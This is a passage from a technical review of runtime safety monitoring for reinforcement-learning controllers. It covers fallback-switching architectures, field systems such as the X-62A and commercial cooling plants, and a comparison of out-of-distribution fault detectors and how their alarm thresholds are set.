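For example, with 39 faulty runs and a setting of 0.05, the bound is 0.075. The bound holds even if the OOD score is poor, though a poor score will cause more false alarms.

The guarantee holds only if deployment conditions come from the same distribution as the recorded runs. If they do not, the bound gains an extra term for the difference, and the researchers note that this term cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. The recorded runs can include rain and snow that the neural network never saw in training, but if fog appears only after deployment, the bound no longer gives a useful figure.

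### Results with a drone and a taxiing aircraft

The first simulations used a drone with a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning. When the camera failed during a landing, the drone with a fallback plan flew away safely, while one with an ordinary planner crashed.

In another test, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A drone with a comparison controller flew normally, looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and came down on the road.

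The researchers then tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft moving along a runway. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The camera network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test conditions included rain, snow and darkness. The OOD score was the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it.

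They used 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every risk setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. In the rest, stopping was unnecessary for safety, though most of these stops presumably followed a real perception error.

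These results do not carry over directly to a reinforcement learning policy, because a planner drove the aircraft and the network only estimated its position. The researchers mention that a designer could instead modify the output of another controller, which could be a learned policy. The method also needs a correct model of the dynamics and a known limit on disturbances, so it protects against a failed camera but not a stuck brake.

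### An immediate or a graded response

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of intervention. A filter makes small changes to the policy's commands. A switch carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then gives control back. A latched switch keeps the fallback in charge for longer, until the system meets a stated condition.

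A controller can also mix the two commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) writes the output as a weighted sum:

$$C=W_1C_{\text{policy}}+W_2C_{\text{fallback}}.$$

In ordinary Simplex, the weights jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The dynamic version allows values in between.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a graded response on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their system repeatedly predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup manoeuvre started now. When the predicted margin is large, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes in more of the backup command, until the backup has full control. A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and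 location, but the aircraft stayed within them every time.

That system measured the distance to known limits with working sensors. Mixing commands in response to an OOD score is riskier because the policy keeps some control when its readings may be wrong. A mixture of two safe commands can also be unsafe. For example, if the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average of the two commands steers straight into it.

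A safer graded response starts with a mild action that is easy to reverse. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example slows from 10 to 8 m/s at the first weak sign of trouble. This takes 8 steps and 3.6 m. The vehicle then has 16.4 m left and needs 6.4 m to stop, so it can travel for another 25 steps before it must brake fully. The mild response extends the limit from 20 steps to 33, which gives the monitor more time to collect evidence.

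### When to return control

Phan and colleagues explain that in early Simplex systems, once the fallback took over, the complex controller stayed off until someone enabled it again. This is safe if the fallback can run indefinitely, but a single false alarm can end the task.

If control returns to the policy automatically at the same boundary where the fallback takes over, it passes rapidly back and forth, because the fallback moves the system just inside the boundary and the policy takes it out again. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning to the policy stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback.

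Phan and colleagues did this with a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the fallback took over if the next action would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle: 0.20 m for braking, 0.20 m for clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between sensors. The policy regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.40 m was the distance the rover could cover in five steps.

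The rover's fallback stopped, turned to a safe heading and drove away, because braking alone would have left the rover beside the obstacle and could never have met this condition. For the artificial pancreas, the policy instead regained control if a simulation predicted no need for another switch within ten time units.

Both conditions assume that a bad action in a known environment caused the switch. After an OOD alarm, being far from an obstacle does not mean that a camera works again. A falling OOD score is not enough either, because the fallback may be hiding the fault, as when a vehicle has stopped and there is no sign of whether its tyres still grip.

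The opposite error can occur if the clean data contains no stationary vehicles. The detector may then keep scoring a safely stopped vehicle as OOD, so the policy never regains control. Engineers can avoid both errors by requiring a direct check of the suspected part, such as a brake test at low speed. Sinha and colleagues' method does not return control to the policy after a fault, a feature they leave to future work.

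### Data collected under the fallback

When the fallback chooses the actions, the records may show slow speeds, large distances and a few repeated commands that were rare in the policy's training. Engineers should mark these steps and keep them out of the clean data for the policy's detector, which could otherwise learn to treat an emergency stop as normal driving.

Such data can also be poor training data for a policy. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a balancing task with two algorithms. In one version, the fallback replaced each unsafe action and the controller learned from the replacement, so it never learned the consequences of its own unsafe actions. When the team later tested these controllers without the fallback, all 1,000 runs led to an unsafe action with both algorithms. In the other version, the controllers learned from their own unsafe actions, each with a large penalty,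 and none of the 1,000 runs failed.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless recommends retraining on the fallback's actions, because this doesn't require simulating what the policy would have done. The two findings are compatible because the later method starts with a trained network and reuses the examples from its original training, whereas the controllers that failed had learned from corrected actions from the start.

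### A fielded system: cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. A reinforcement learning agent controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each experiment lasted three months. Compared with Trane's controller, the agent reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

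The fallback was Trane's existing rule-based controller, which ran each plant by default. Every five minutes, the agent could recommend settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Control went back to the rules automatically in two cases:

- The agent exceeded one of its constraints by more than a permitted amount.
- It found no action that met all its constraints, because of a software error or a conflict between them.

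Staff could also switch the agent off. After they did, someone at Trane had to flip a switch before it could take over again.

The automatic triggers were therefore fixed limits and the absence of a valid action. No OOD score triggered a hand-over. The agent did estimate its uncertainty, from the disagreement between ten neural networks, but used it to choose between actions. If $\mu$ is the average prediction for a constrained quantity such as a temperature, $\sigma$ is the spread of the ten predictions and $u$ is the upper limit, the agent kept an action only if

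$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u,$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1. Greater uncertainty thus removed more actions. It could lead to a hand-over only indirectly, by leaving none.

A fixed limit suited this system because small, brief violations were acceptable. The rules could take over after a temperature had gone slightly too high and still correct it. In the braking example, even a small, brief violation is unacceptable, so a trigger that waits for one would be useless.

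During the experiments, temperature sensors drifted, and recalibration made their readings jump. The team retrained the agent every day, which helped it adapt to these changes. A frozen policy would have needed a monitor more.

The project also shows how much the fallback's data can differ from the agent's. The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data as the agent but had repeated many of the same settings. Networks trained on this data often predicted energy use from the state alone, regardless of the proposed action. The team eventually trained only on data collected while the agent was in control. They also excluded the first two hours after each planned change of controller from the energy comparison, because the previous controller's effects lingered.

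Google's data centres use a similar arrangement. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state when the AI violates a safety constraint. It also discards low-confidence actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as reinforcement learning without confirmation from a public primary source, though Luo and colleagues describe its algorithm as similar to their own.

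The X-62A, a test aircraft, also relies on fixed limits when it flies under experimental control. Hobbs and colleagues explain that its "safety trips" turn off the experimental controller and restore normal F-16 handling. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits and date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged when it added machine learning. Safety pilots on board can also disengage the AI, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfight tests.

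The trip conditions do not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can change the AI without redesigning the safeguard. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team can update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. An OOD detector fitted to one policy's clean data would need to be rechecked after each update, because the new policy may fly through different states.

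## Choosing the score

Each of the X-62A's safety trips compares one quantity with a known limit. An OOD score has to reduce a whole situation to a single number, and a fault can raise that number only if it changes the inputs used to compute it. Engineers therefore choose a score by working out whether each expected fault would show up in single states, in the step from one state to the next, or only in a pattern over several steps.

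### Distance and density of states

The simplest scores compare the current state with clean states. Let $x$ be the current readings, $\mu$ their average in the clean data and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The Mahalanobis score, in the form that Mittag and colleagues use in OOD-RL-Bench, is

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

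where the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable when data are scarce. Suppose two readings each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both read 1, the score is about 1.05 (with $\lambda=0$). If one reads 1 and the other −1, it is 20, although each reading is just as ordinary as before.

This score assumes that clean states form one roughly elliptical cloud. If they form two separate clusters, a point midway between them can score zero even though no clean state lies there. Kernel density estimation avoids the problem by placing a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ clean states $x_i$ and averaging the bumps. The score is high where this average is low:

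$$z=-\log\Bigl(\epsilon+\operatorname{average}_{i\le n}\,K_h(x-x_i)\Bigr).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The method works less well when there are many readings, because clean states then lie far apart and most of the space between them looks empty. In their later study of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.816 for kernel density with LunarLander's 8 readings, but only 0.666 with the 45 readings of a simulated humanoid robot. The average for the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.753 to 0.959.

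Both scores can flag a rare but normal phase as a fault. Haider and colleagues observed this in Cart-Pole, where the cart moves briefly from its starting position to a stable one and then stays there. The short opening phase supplies few clean states, so density scores ranked it as more anomalous than the later steps, in which the physics had changed by 1%. A Gaussian density score had an AUROC of 0.27, far worse than guessing.

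The same distance can work on a policy network's internal features instead of raw readings, which helps when the input is an image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took $f(s)$, the output of the layer just before the policy's final one, and fitted a separate mean and covariance for each action $c$. The score is the distance to the nearest of these clouds:

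$$M(s)=\min_c\,(f(s)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(s)-\mu_c).$$

They tested it on six Atari games with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. When they altered images slightly to make the policy choose its least likely action, accuracy was between 88% and 99.8%. But when they showed a Breakout policy images from two other games, accuracy was 50%. A robust version, which fits each cloud to the most compact subset of its data, raised this to about 90%. The robust version did not help when an Asterix policy received images from Space Invaders, and accuracy stayed below 50% with both versions.

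These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, so some of the failures may come from the threshold rather than the score. Failures may also occur because a policy network keeps only the information that helps it choose actions, which may not include the features that distinguish foreign images.

### Reconstruction error

If $f$ is the part of an autoencoder that compresses the input and $g$ the part that rebuilds it, the score after training on clean data is

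$$z=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert_2^2.$$

Sinha and colleagues used such a score in a simulated taxiing aircraft, on camera images for which the distance between pixel values would be a poor guide. The input can also be a list of readings, a complete transition or a window of several steps. If the input is a single state, the score, like the distances above, cannot respond to an abnormal step between two normal states.

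The score also depends on the autoencoder reconstructing clean inputs more accurately than others. A network that learned to copy any input exactly would give every fault a score of zero. The autoencoder in OOD-RL-Bench did fairly well on several of the nine faults but was not the best detector for any of them.

### The policy's own uncertainty

A policy that assigns probabilities to its actions already supplies a possible score, its entropy:

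$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

With four engine commands, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Calculating it takes almost no compute and requires no clean data beyond what is needed to set the threshold. But entropy can be high in a familiar state where two commands are equally good, and low far from the training data, where ReLU networks tend to be overconfident.

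The other option is to train several value networks and measure how far their estimates spread. With $B$ networks $Q_b$ and their average $\bar Q$, the score is

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(Q_b(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\bigr)^2.$$

The Munich group's bootstrap method distinguished the mirrored grid from the familiar one this way in 2019. The reasoning, summarised in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), is that uncertainty from lack of data rises roughly as the density of the training data falls. On this reasoning, a value ensemble is an indirect density score and, like a direct one, misses a fault that leads from one familiar state to another.

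This family's accuracy is hard to compare with that of the others. Haider and colleagues left the 2019 method out of their experiments because it works only with discrete actions, and none of the fifteen detectors in Mittag and colleagues' study uses the policy's outputs. Most of the evidence for this family comes from early tests in small environments.

### Disagreement and prediction error

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers can train $M$ such models, each on a different random sample of clean transitions, and measure how much their predictions $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ disagree:

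$$z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\bigr\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\bar s_{t+1}$ is their average. The monitor can calculate this before the agent acts, but the formula leaves out the real next state, so the score stays low if the engine fails in a familiar state.

Prediction error includes the outcome. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues has five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state. From each network's prediction, the method draws 200 possible next states. With $d$ readings in each state, the score is the error of the closest of these 1,000 samples:

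$$z_t=\min_{b,k}\;\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\bigr)^2.$$

The score uses the minimum because one accurate sample is enough to show that the outcome was plausible. In the earlier example of a gust that pushes the lander left or right, a wide prediction has samples near both outcomes. The minimum gave better results than the mean, median or maximum. In theory, with enough samples, at least one would fall close to any outcome, including an abnormal one, but the researchers did not see this happen with 200 samples per network.

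They also used the same five networks to compare prediction error with disagreement, measured as the spread of the samples. With severe faults, the AUROC in Cart-Pole was 0.96 for prediction error and 0.49 for disagreement. For a simulated arm reaching towards a target, the values were 0.89 and 0.48. They suspect that in abnormal states the networks often make similar mistakes, all with high confidence.

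Severe faults in Cart-Pole also show that a state score can miss a fault when a good policy compensates for it. The policy corrected the disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2% and the cart stayed among familiar states. A score based on the distance to the nearest clean states had an AUROC of 0.49. Adding the action and the next state to its input raised the AUROC to 0.65, still far below PEDM's 0.96.

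PEDM is weaker when an error builds up slowly. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for random sensor noise across seven tasks. For sensor drift, it fell to 0.57 in Cart-Pole and 0.63 for a simulated walking robot.

### A fault among normal states

A small calculation shows why these families react so differently. Suppose a lander's vertical speed changes by +0.2 m/s per step when the main engine fires and by −0.1 m/s when it is off. In the clean data, the speed has a mean of −1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a dynamics model predicts the next speed with a typical error of 0.02. If $v$ is the new speed and $\hat v$ the prediction, two simple scores are

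$$z_{\text{state}}=\left(\frac{v+1.0}{0.5}\right)^2,\qquad z_{\text{transition}}=\left(\frac{v-\hat v}{0.02}\right)^2.$$

From step 3, the engine control is stuck on "off".

| Step | Speed before | Command | Predicted speed | Actual speed | State score | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | Off | −1.10 | −1.11 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1.11 | Main | −0.91 | −0.90 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
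| 3 | −0.90 | Main | −0.70 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 225 |
| 4 | −1.00 | Main | −0.80 | −1.10 | 0.04 | 225 |
| 5 | −1.10 | Off | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.20 | Main | −1.00 | −1.30 | 0.36 | 225 |

With a threshold of 4, the transition score raises an alarm on the first faulty step. The state score is at its lowest in the table at that step, because the speed happens to equal the clean average. If the lander keeps losing 0.1 m/s per step, the state score first exceeds 4 at step 14, when the speed reaches −2.1 m/s.

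Ensemble disagreement would also stay low at step 3, since firing the main engine at −0.90 m/s is a familiar input. Policy entropy would stay low too if the policy normally gives one action most of the probability at that speed. A transition model would miss the fault if it didn't receive the command as an input. If the engine fires on half of all clean steps, the model would predict an average change of +0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its score would be about 1 on every step, before and after the fault.

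At step 5, the transition score returns to zero because the policy commands what the stuck control is already doing. This may explain an OOD-RL-Bench result that seems to contradict the example. Kernel density had the best AUROC for the stuck engine control, 0.919, ahead of PEDM. AUROC counts every step after the fault begins. A lander that has drifted into unusual states tends to stay in them, but its transitions look wrong only when the command and the stuck action differ. However, the density score took 45 steps on average to raise an alarm, which could be too late for the fallback.

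### Statistics over a window

Some faults leave every state and every transition looking plausible and show up only in the pattern over several steps. Sensor noise is an example if it persists from one step to the next instead of changing at random. Nasvytis and colleagues generated such noise with

$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous error remains. Suppose the error $Y_t$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ with and without this persistence. The change in error between two consecutive steps then has a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-\phi)$. It is $2\sigma^2$ for purely random noise but only $0.1\sigma^2$ when $\phi$ is 0.95. The readings move more smoothly than before, so prediction error has little reason to rise.

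The method that they designed for such faults, DEXTER, works as follows.

1. Take the last ten values of one reading, such as tilt.
2. Calculate a long list of statistics from them, including the minimum, the number of peaks, the correlation between neighbouring values and the strength of different frequencies. Aljaafari and colleagues count 794.
3. Pass the list to an isolation forest, which consists of many random trees that keep splitting the clean data at random values. An unusual point ends up alone after few splits, and this gives it a high score.
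4. Repeat for every reading, each with its own forest, and average the scores.

The policies were trained with random noise, and the fault changed only how that noise was correlated over time. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations and in 11 of 12 where the noise disturbed the environment's state. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 in the first set and 0.57 in the second. It was much higher, 0.81 to 0.87, in one group of tests, where each error in the reaching arm's observations depended on the one before.

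The order reversed for severe changes in physics or actions. In Cart-Pole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 on these changes and DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's lower scores to its need for a window of data. That explanation seems incomplete, because DEXTER did better on the minor versions of the same faults (0.72 to 0.76) with the same window.

DEXTER ignores actions, so it cannot compare a command with its result. It also treats each reading separately and then averages the results, so a fault in one of eight sensors directly affects only an eighth of the final score.

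DEEDEE keeps the forests and the ten-step window but replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the values before it:

$$k=s\cdot\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right).$$

Here $w$ is the window length, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. Aljaafari and colleagues set $s$ to 1.5 and tuned $\sigma$ on 100 extra episodes. If all ten values are equal, $k$ is 1.5. If the latest value differs from each of the other nine by 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 1, the sum is 2.25 and $k$ falls to 0.16.

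The mean responds to a change in the general level of a reading, and the similarity responds to a change in its short-term behaviour. Neither depends on the order of the first nine values, so both would stay the same if a software error shuffled them, even though the shuffled readings would no longer describe a possible movement.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The widest comparison of these families is the November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues, which also introduced a new score, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). Prediction error can be large because a transition is abnormal, or because that kind of transition is always hard to predict, as when a robot's foot strikes the ground. ACTI is meant to separate the two cases by adding a reverse model that predicts the current state from the next state and the action. Difficulties that affect both directions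 should then cancel out.

If $q_f$ and $q_r$ are the probability densities that the forward and reverse models assign to what happened, the contrast is

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

ACTI measures how far this lies from its usual value at the same point in a clean episode:

$$z_t=\frac{|\,i_t-\mu(t)\,|}{\sigma(t)},$$

where $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation at step $t$. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$. The distance from normal matters in both directions. In a simplified version of Breakout, the AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute value, but 0.491 and 0.548 when only low or only high contrasts, or the reverse, counted as abnormal.

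The team trained ten policies in each of six environments: LunarLander, the simplified Breakout, a two-part pendulum called Acrobot, and the walking robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The four faults were noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator, each applied at five strengths. The AUROCs in the table are matched-time, meaning they compare faulty and clean runs at the same time step, so that normal changes during an episode don't count as detection.

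| Detector | Average AUROC | Lowest environment | Highest environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.909 (Breakout) | 0.988 (Humanoid) |
| ACTI with a state-action distance | 0.957 | 0.907 (Breakout) | 0.985 (Humanoid) |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.908 (Breakout) | 0.981 (Humanoid) |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.805 (Breakout) | 0.981 (Humanoid) |
| Prediction error of a single model | 0.911 | 0.821 (Breakout) | 0.958 (Humanoid) |
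| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.832 (Acrobot) | 0.958 (Humanoid) |
| DEXTER with accumulated scores | 0.900 | 0.791 (Breakout) | 0.977 (HalfCheetah) |
| Simple window statistics | 0.898 | 0.698 (Acrobot) | 0.974 (Humanoid) |
| Disagreement between models | 0.864 | 0.808 (Breakout) | 0.912 (Ant) |
| State-action distance | 0.862 | 0.683 (LunarLander) | 0.936 (Humanoid) |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.780 (Acrobot) | 0.939 (Humanoid) |
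| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.645 (Acrobot) | 0.959 (Humanoid) |
| Accumulated state deviations | 0.740 | 0.585 (Breakout) | 0.884 (Ant) |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.652 (Ant) | 0.816 (LunarLander) |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.630 | 0.439 (Breakout) | 0.755 (HalfCheetah) |

ACTI's advantage was greatest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. At higher fault strengths, the AUROCs of the transition-based detectors differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

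The averages cover only the four faults, out of nine candidates, that met the study's conditions in all six environments. Three of them alter sensor readings after a clean run has ended, and the fourth, a stuck actuator, acts during the run. None directly changes the physics, so a team mainly worried about a heavier load or worn joints should give these rankings less weight.

### Why the researchers recommend the forward-only model

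Mittag and colleagues removed the reverse model to test whether it was useful. The simpler version, ACTI-Forward, scores each step by $-\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and keeps ACTI's adjustment for the time step and its 20-step average. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, which was not a statistically significant difference. It was slightly but significantly better on AUPRC, a related measure that depends on how many of the flagged steps are truly faulty, and it raised alarms about two steps sooner. It also needs one trained model instead of two, so the researchers recommend it over ACTI.

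The paper offers two explanations for why the reverse model added nothing. The adjustment for each time step may already remove the predictable difficulties that the contrast was supposed to cancel. The two models are also trained on the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar to provide separate information.

Much of ACTI's lead over older prediction-error scores seems to come from how it processes the errors. At the middle fault strength, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and adjusting for the time step raised it by 0.009. ACTI's average lead over PEDM, whose score is the plain error at one step as the study describes it, was 0.041. The prediction error of a single model, which resembles ACTI-Forward without these additions, averaged 0.911, while ACTI-Forward's results imply an average of about 0.960. A team that already runs PEDM could therefore try the same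 processing before replacing PEDM.

Giving the models the action raised the average AUROC by only 0.010 and triggered alarms about six steps earlier. The action mattered much less here than in the lander example, where a model without the command was useless. These policies almost always choose the same action in the same state, apart from a little added randomness. If a lander always fires its main engine at a certain speed and height, a model can learn from the state alone what should happen next. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger benefit for policies that vary their actions more, but they did not test this.

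### Do two statistics suffice?

Aljaafari and colleagues argue that two statistics are enough because faults mainly affect trajectories by shifting their level or changing their short-term shape. Across 24 tests with time-correlated noise, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16, lower in 7 and equal in 1. It was higher than PEDM's in 23. This is strong evidence that most of DEXTER's 794 statistics are unnecessary for detecting that kind of fault.

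The evidence is weaker for changes in physics and actions. DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72 on five severe faults on the reaching arm, while PEDM's was at least 0.95 on four of them. In a few of these tests, the mean alone did slightly better than both statistics together, for example 0.68 compared with 0.65 for a persistent force on the arm.

Nobody has compared DEEDEE directly with ACTI. Mittag and colleagues did not include DEEDEE among their fifteen detectors, and the DEEDEE paper appeared a year before ACTI. Both studies include DEXTER and PEDM, but we can't use those results to rank DEEDEE against ACTI indirectly, because the studies used different environments and faults, and DEEDEE's tests did not match time steps.

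The closest substitute in the November study is a detector that uses simple window statistics: the mean, spread and step-to-step differences of each reading. It beat DEXTER in five of the six environments, which supports the idea that a few statistics can replace hundreds. In Acrobot, however, it scored 0.698, compared with 0.832 for DEXTER and 0.951 for ACTI. A short list of statistics can thus work very well in one system and poorly in another, so a team would have to test it on faults in its own system before relying on it.

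### Faults that remain hard

Late readings are hard to detect with any family of scores, not only those that look at one state at a time. The states in late readings really occurred, and so did the transitions between them. The only mismatch is between the readings and the current action, and it mostly disappears when the policy repeats one action for longer than the delay.

For late readings in LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.504 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.517 for ACTI without actions, about 0.68 for ACTI with actions, and 0.733 for PEDM, the best result. Using actions therefore raised ACTI's AUROC by about 0.16 for this fault, although the average gain was only 0.010. In Breakout, DEXTER with accumulated scores was best at 0.720, while PEDM reached only 0.540.

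A change in physics that affects only one command is also hard. In OOD-RL-Bench, movements became larger only when the policy commanded the main engine, and the best AUROC was 0.636. Part of the difficulty lies in the measurement, which counts every step after the onset as faulty. Suppose the policy gives that command on 20% of steps. A score that is perfect on those steps and no better than chance on the rest has an AUROC of

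$$0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.5=0.60,$$

even though it could raise an alarm the first time the fault has any effect. Averaging over 20 steps spreads the signal to neighbouring steps, which may be why ACTI reached 0.894 for a similar fault in Breakout while PEDM stayed at 0.600. It did not help much in Acrobot, where no detector exceeded 0.65.

Gradual wear at first causes errors too small to distinguish from normal variation. In the November study, the best AUROC for it in LunarLander was 0.729. Very small permanent changes also cause errors this small, and these errors never grow. When Haider and colleagues changed physics or actions by 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58. They consider this acceptable because the policy's reward hardly changed either, but a small average loss of reward could hide a rare serious accident.

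### Matching scores to faults

The table lists a suggested first score to try for each kind of fault. The AUROC for persistent sensor noise comes from the Cart-Pole tests of DEXTER and DEEDEE. The others are the best LunarLander results in OOD-RL-Bench. Those results come from one policy, so they are not forecasts for another system.

| Expected fault | Score to try first | AUROC | Main limitation |
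|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or scrambled readings | Simple window statistics | 0.998 to 0.999 | Much weaker in some environments, such as Acrobot |
| Sudden shift in the level or spread of readings | Kernel density or Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | Density suffers when there are many readings |
| Sensor noise that persists between steps | DEXTER or DEEDEE | 0.81 to 0.96 | Neither uses actions or relations between readings |
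| Stuck engine control | Prediction error given the action, with kernel density for later drift | 0.919 (density) | No prediction error while the command matches the stuck action |
| Change in mass or engine power | Prediction error given the action | 0.927 | Falls to 0.608 for a weak change |
| Gradual wear | Prediction error given the action, averaged over time | 0.869 | Early errors are very small |
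| Altered response to one command | Prediction error given the action | 0.636 | No direct signal on other steps |
| Late readings | Prediction error given the action | 0.697 | Little signal while the policy repeats an action |

If a monitor can use only one score, a forward model that receives the action is the most sensible default because it covers the widest range of faults in the table.

### Running two scores together

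No single score in the table covers the whole list, so combining a prediction error with a window or density score is a natural choice. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running DEXTER and PEDM together, because DEXTER did better on persistent noise and minor faults and PEDM did better on severe faults. They left testing the combination to future work.

Mittag and colleagues tested an equally weighted combination of ACTI and a Mahalanobis distance for the current state and action. The distance was meant for cases where the agent has entered unfamiliar states but the physics is unchanged. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.958 for ACTI alone, and it raised alarms nearly five steps later. It did better than ACTI in Acrobot, where the AUROCs were 0.966 and 0.951.

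One likely reason is that averaging dilutes a rise in only one score. If a fault raises the transition score from 1 to 4 and leaves the distance at 1, the average rises only to 2.5. Another is that ACTI already detected the four faults well, which left few missed cases for the distance to catch. The result is evidence against that mixture, but only weak evidence about pairs whose strengths differ more, such as DEXTER and PEDM.

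A monitor can instead give each score its own threshold and raise an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, so that a low score cannot offset a high one. This can cause more false alarms. If each score flags 5% of clean steps, the pair can flag up to 10%. Keeping the total at 5% means raising both thresholds, which makes each score less sensitive. A second score is worth adding only if it catches faults on the team's list that the first one misses, or if it catches them in time for the fallback when the first one does not.

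## Setting the threshold and the alarm rule

Engineers often have to set a threshold before they have seen the faults it should catch. Sinha and colleagues could set theirs using recorded runs that contained faults, but no such runs exist for most entries in a specification. Engineers therefore usually calibrate on clean data alone. They run the policy under training conditions, record the scores and set the threshold so that few scores exceed it. This controls how often the monitor interrupts normal operation, but not how many faults it catches or how quickly, because the calibration data contain no faults.

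The calibration episodes should be separate from those that trained the detector. A dynamics model usually predicts its own training transitions better than new ones, so a threshold based on its errors on the training transitions would be too low and would cause extra false alarms in service. In their November study, Mittag and colleagues collected four separate sets of clean episodes for each policy: 30 to fit the detectors, 20 to estimate the usual score at each time step, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing.

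### Percentiles, maximum scores and baselines for each time step

The Munich group's 2020 paper sets the threshold at the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation, according to Chobanov's 2023 master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of clean steps exceed this threshold, or about three per second for a controller that runs 20 steps a second. Otherwise, the rate has to be measured.

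Setting the threshold at a percentile of the clean scores requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. With 20,000 clean scores, 1,000 exceed the 95th percentile, so engineers set the alarm rate on clean data directly by choosing the percentile. The November study used this rule for nearly every detector.

Setting the threshold at the maximum clean score instead of the 95th percentile would have caused no false alarms in the calibration data, but it makes the threshold depend on a single step. Suppose every clean score is below 6 except for one hard touchdown that scores 40. The 95th percentile hardly changes, while the maximum rises to 40, and the monitor then misses a fault that scores 30. The maximum also tends to rise as the team records more flights, so extra calibration data makes the monitor less sensitive.

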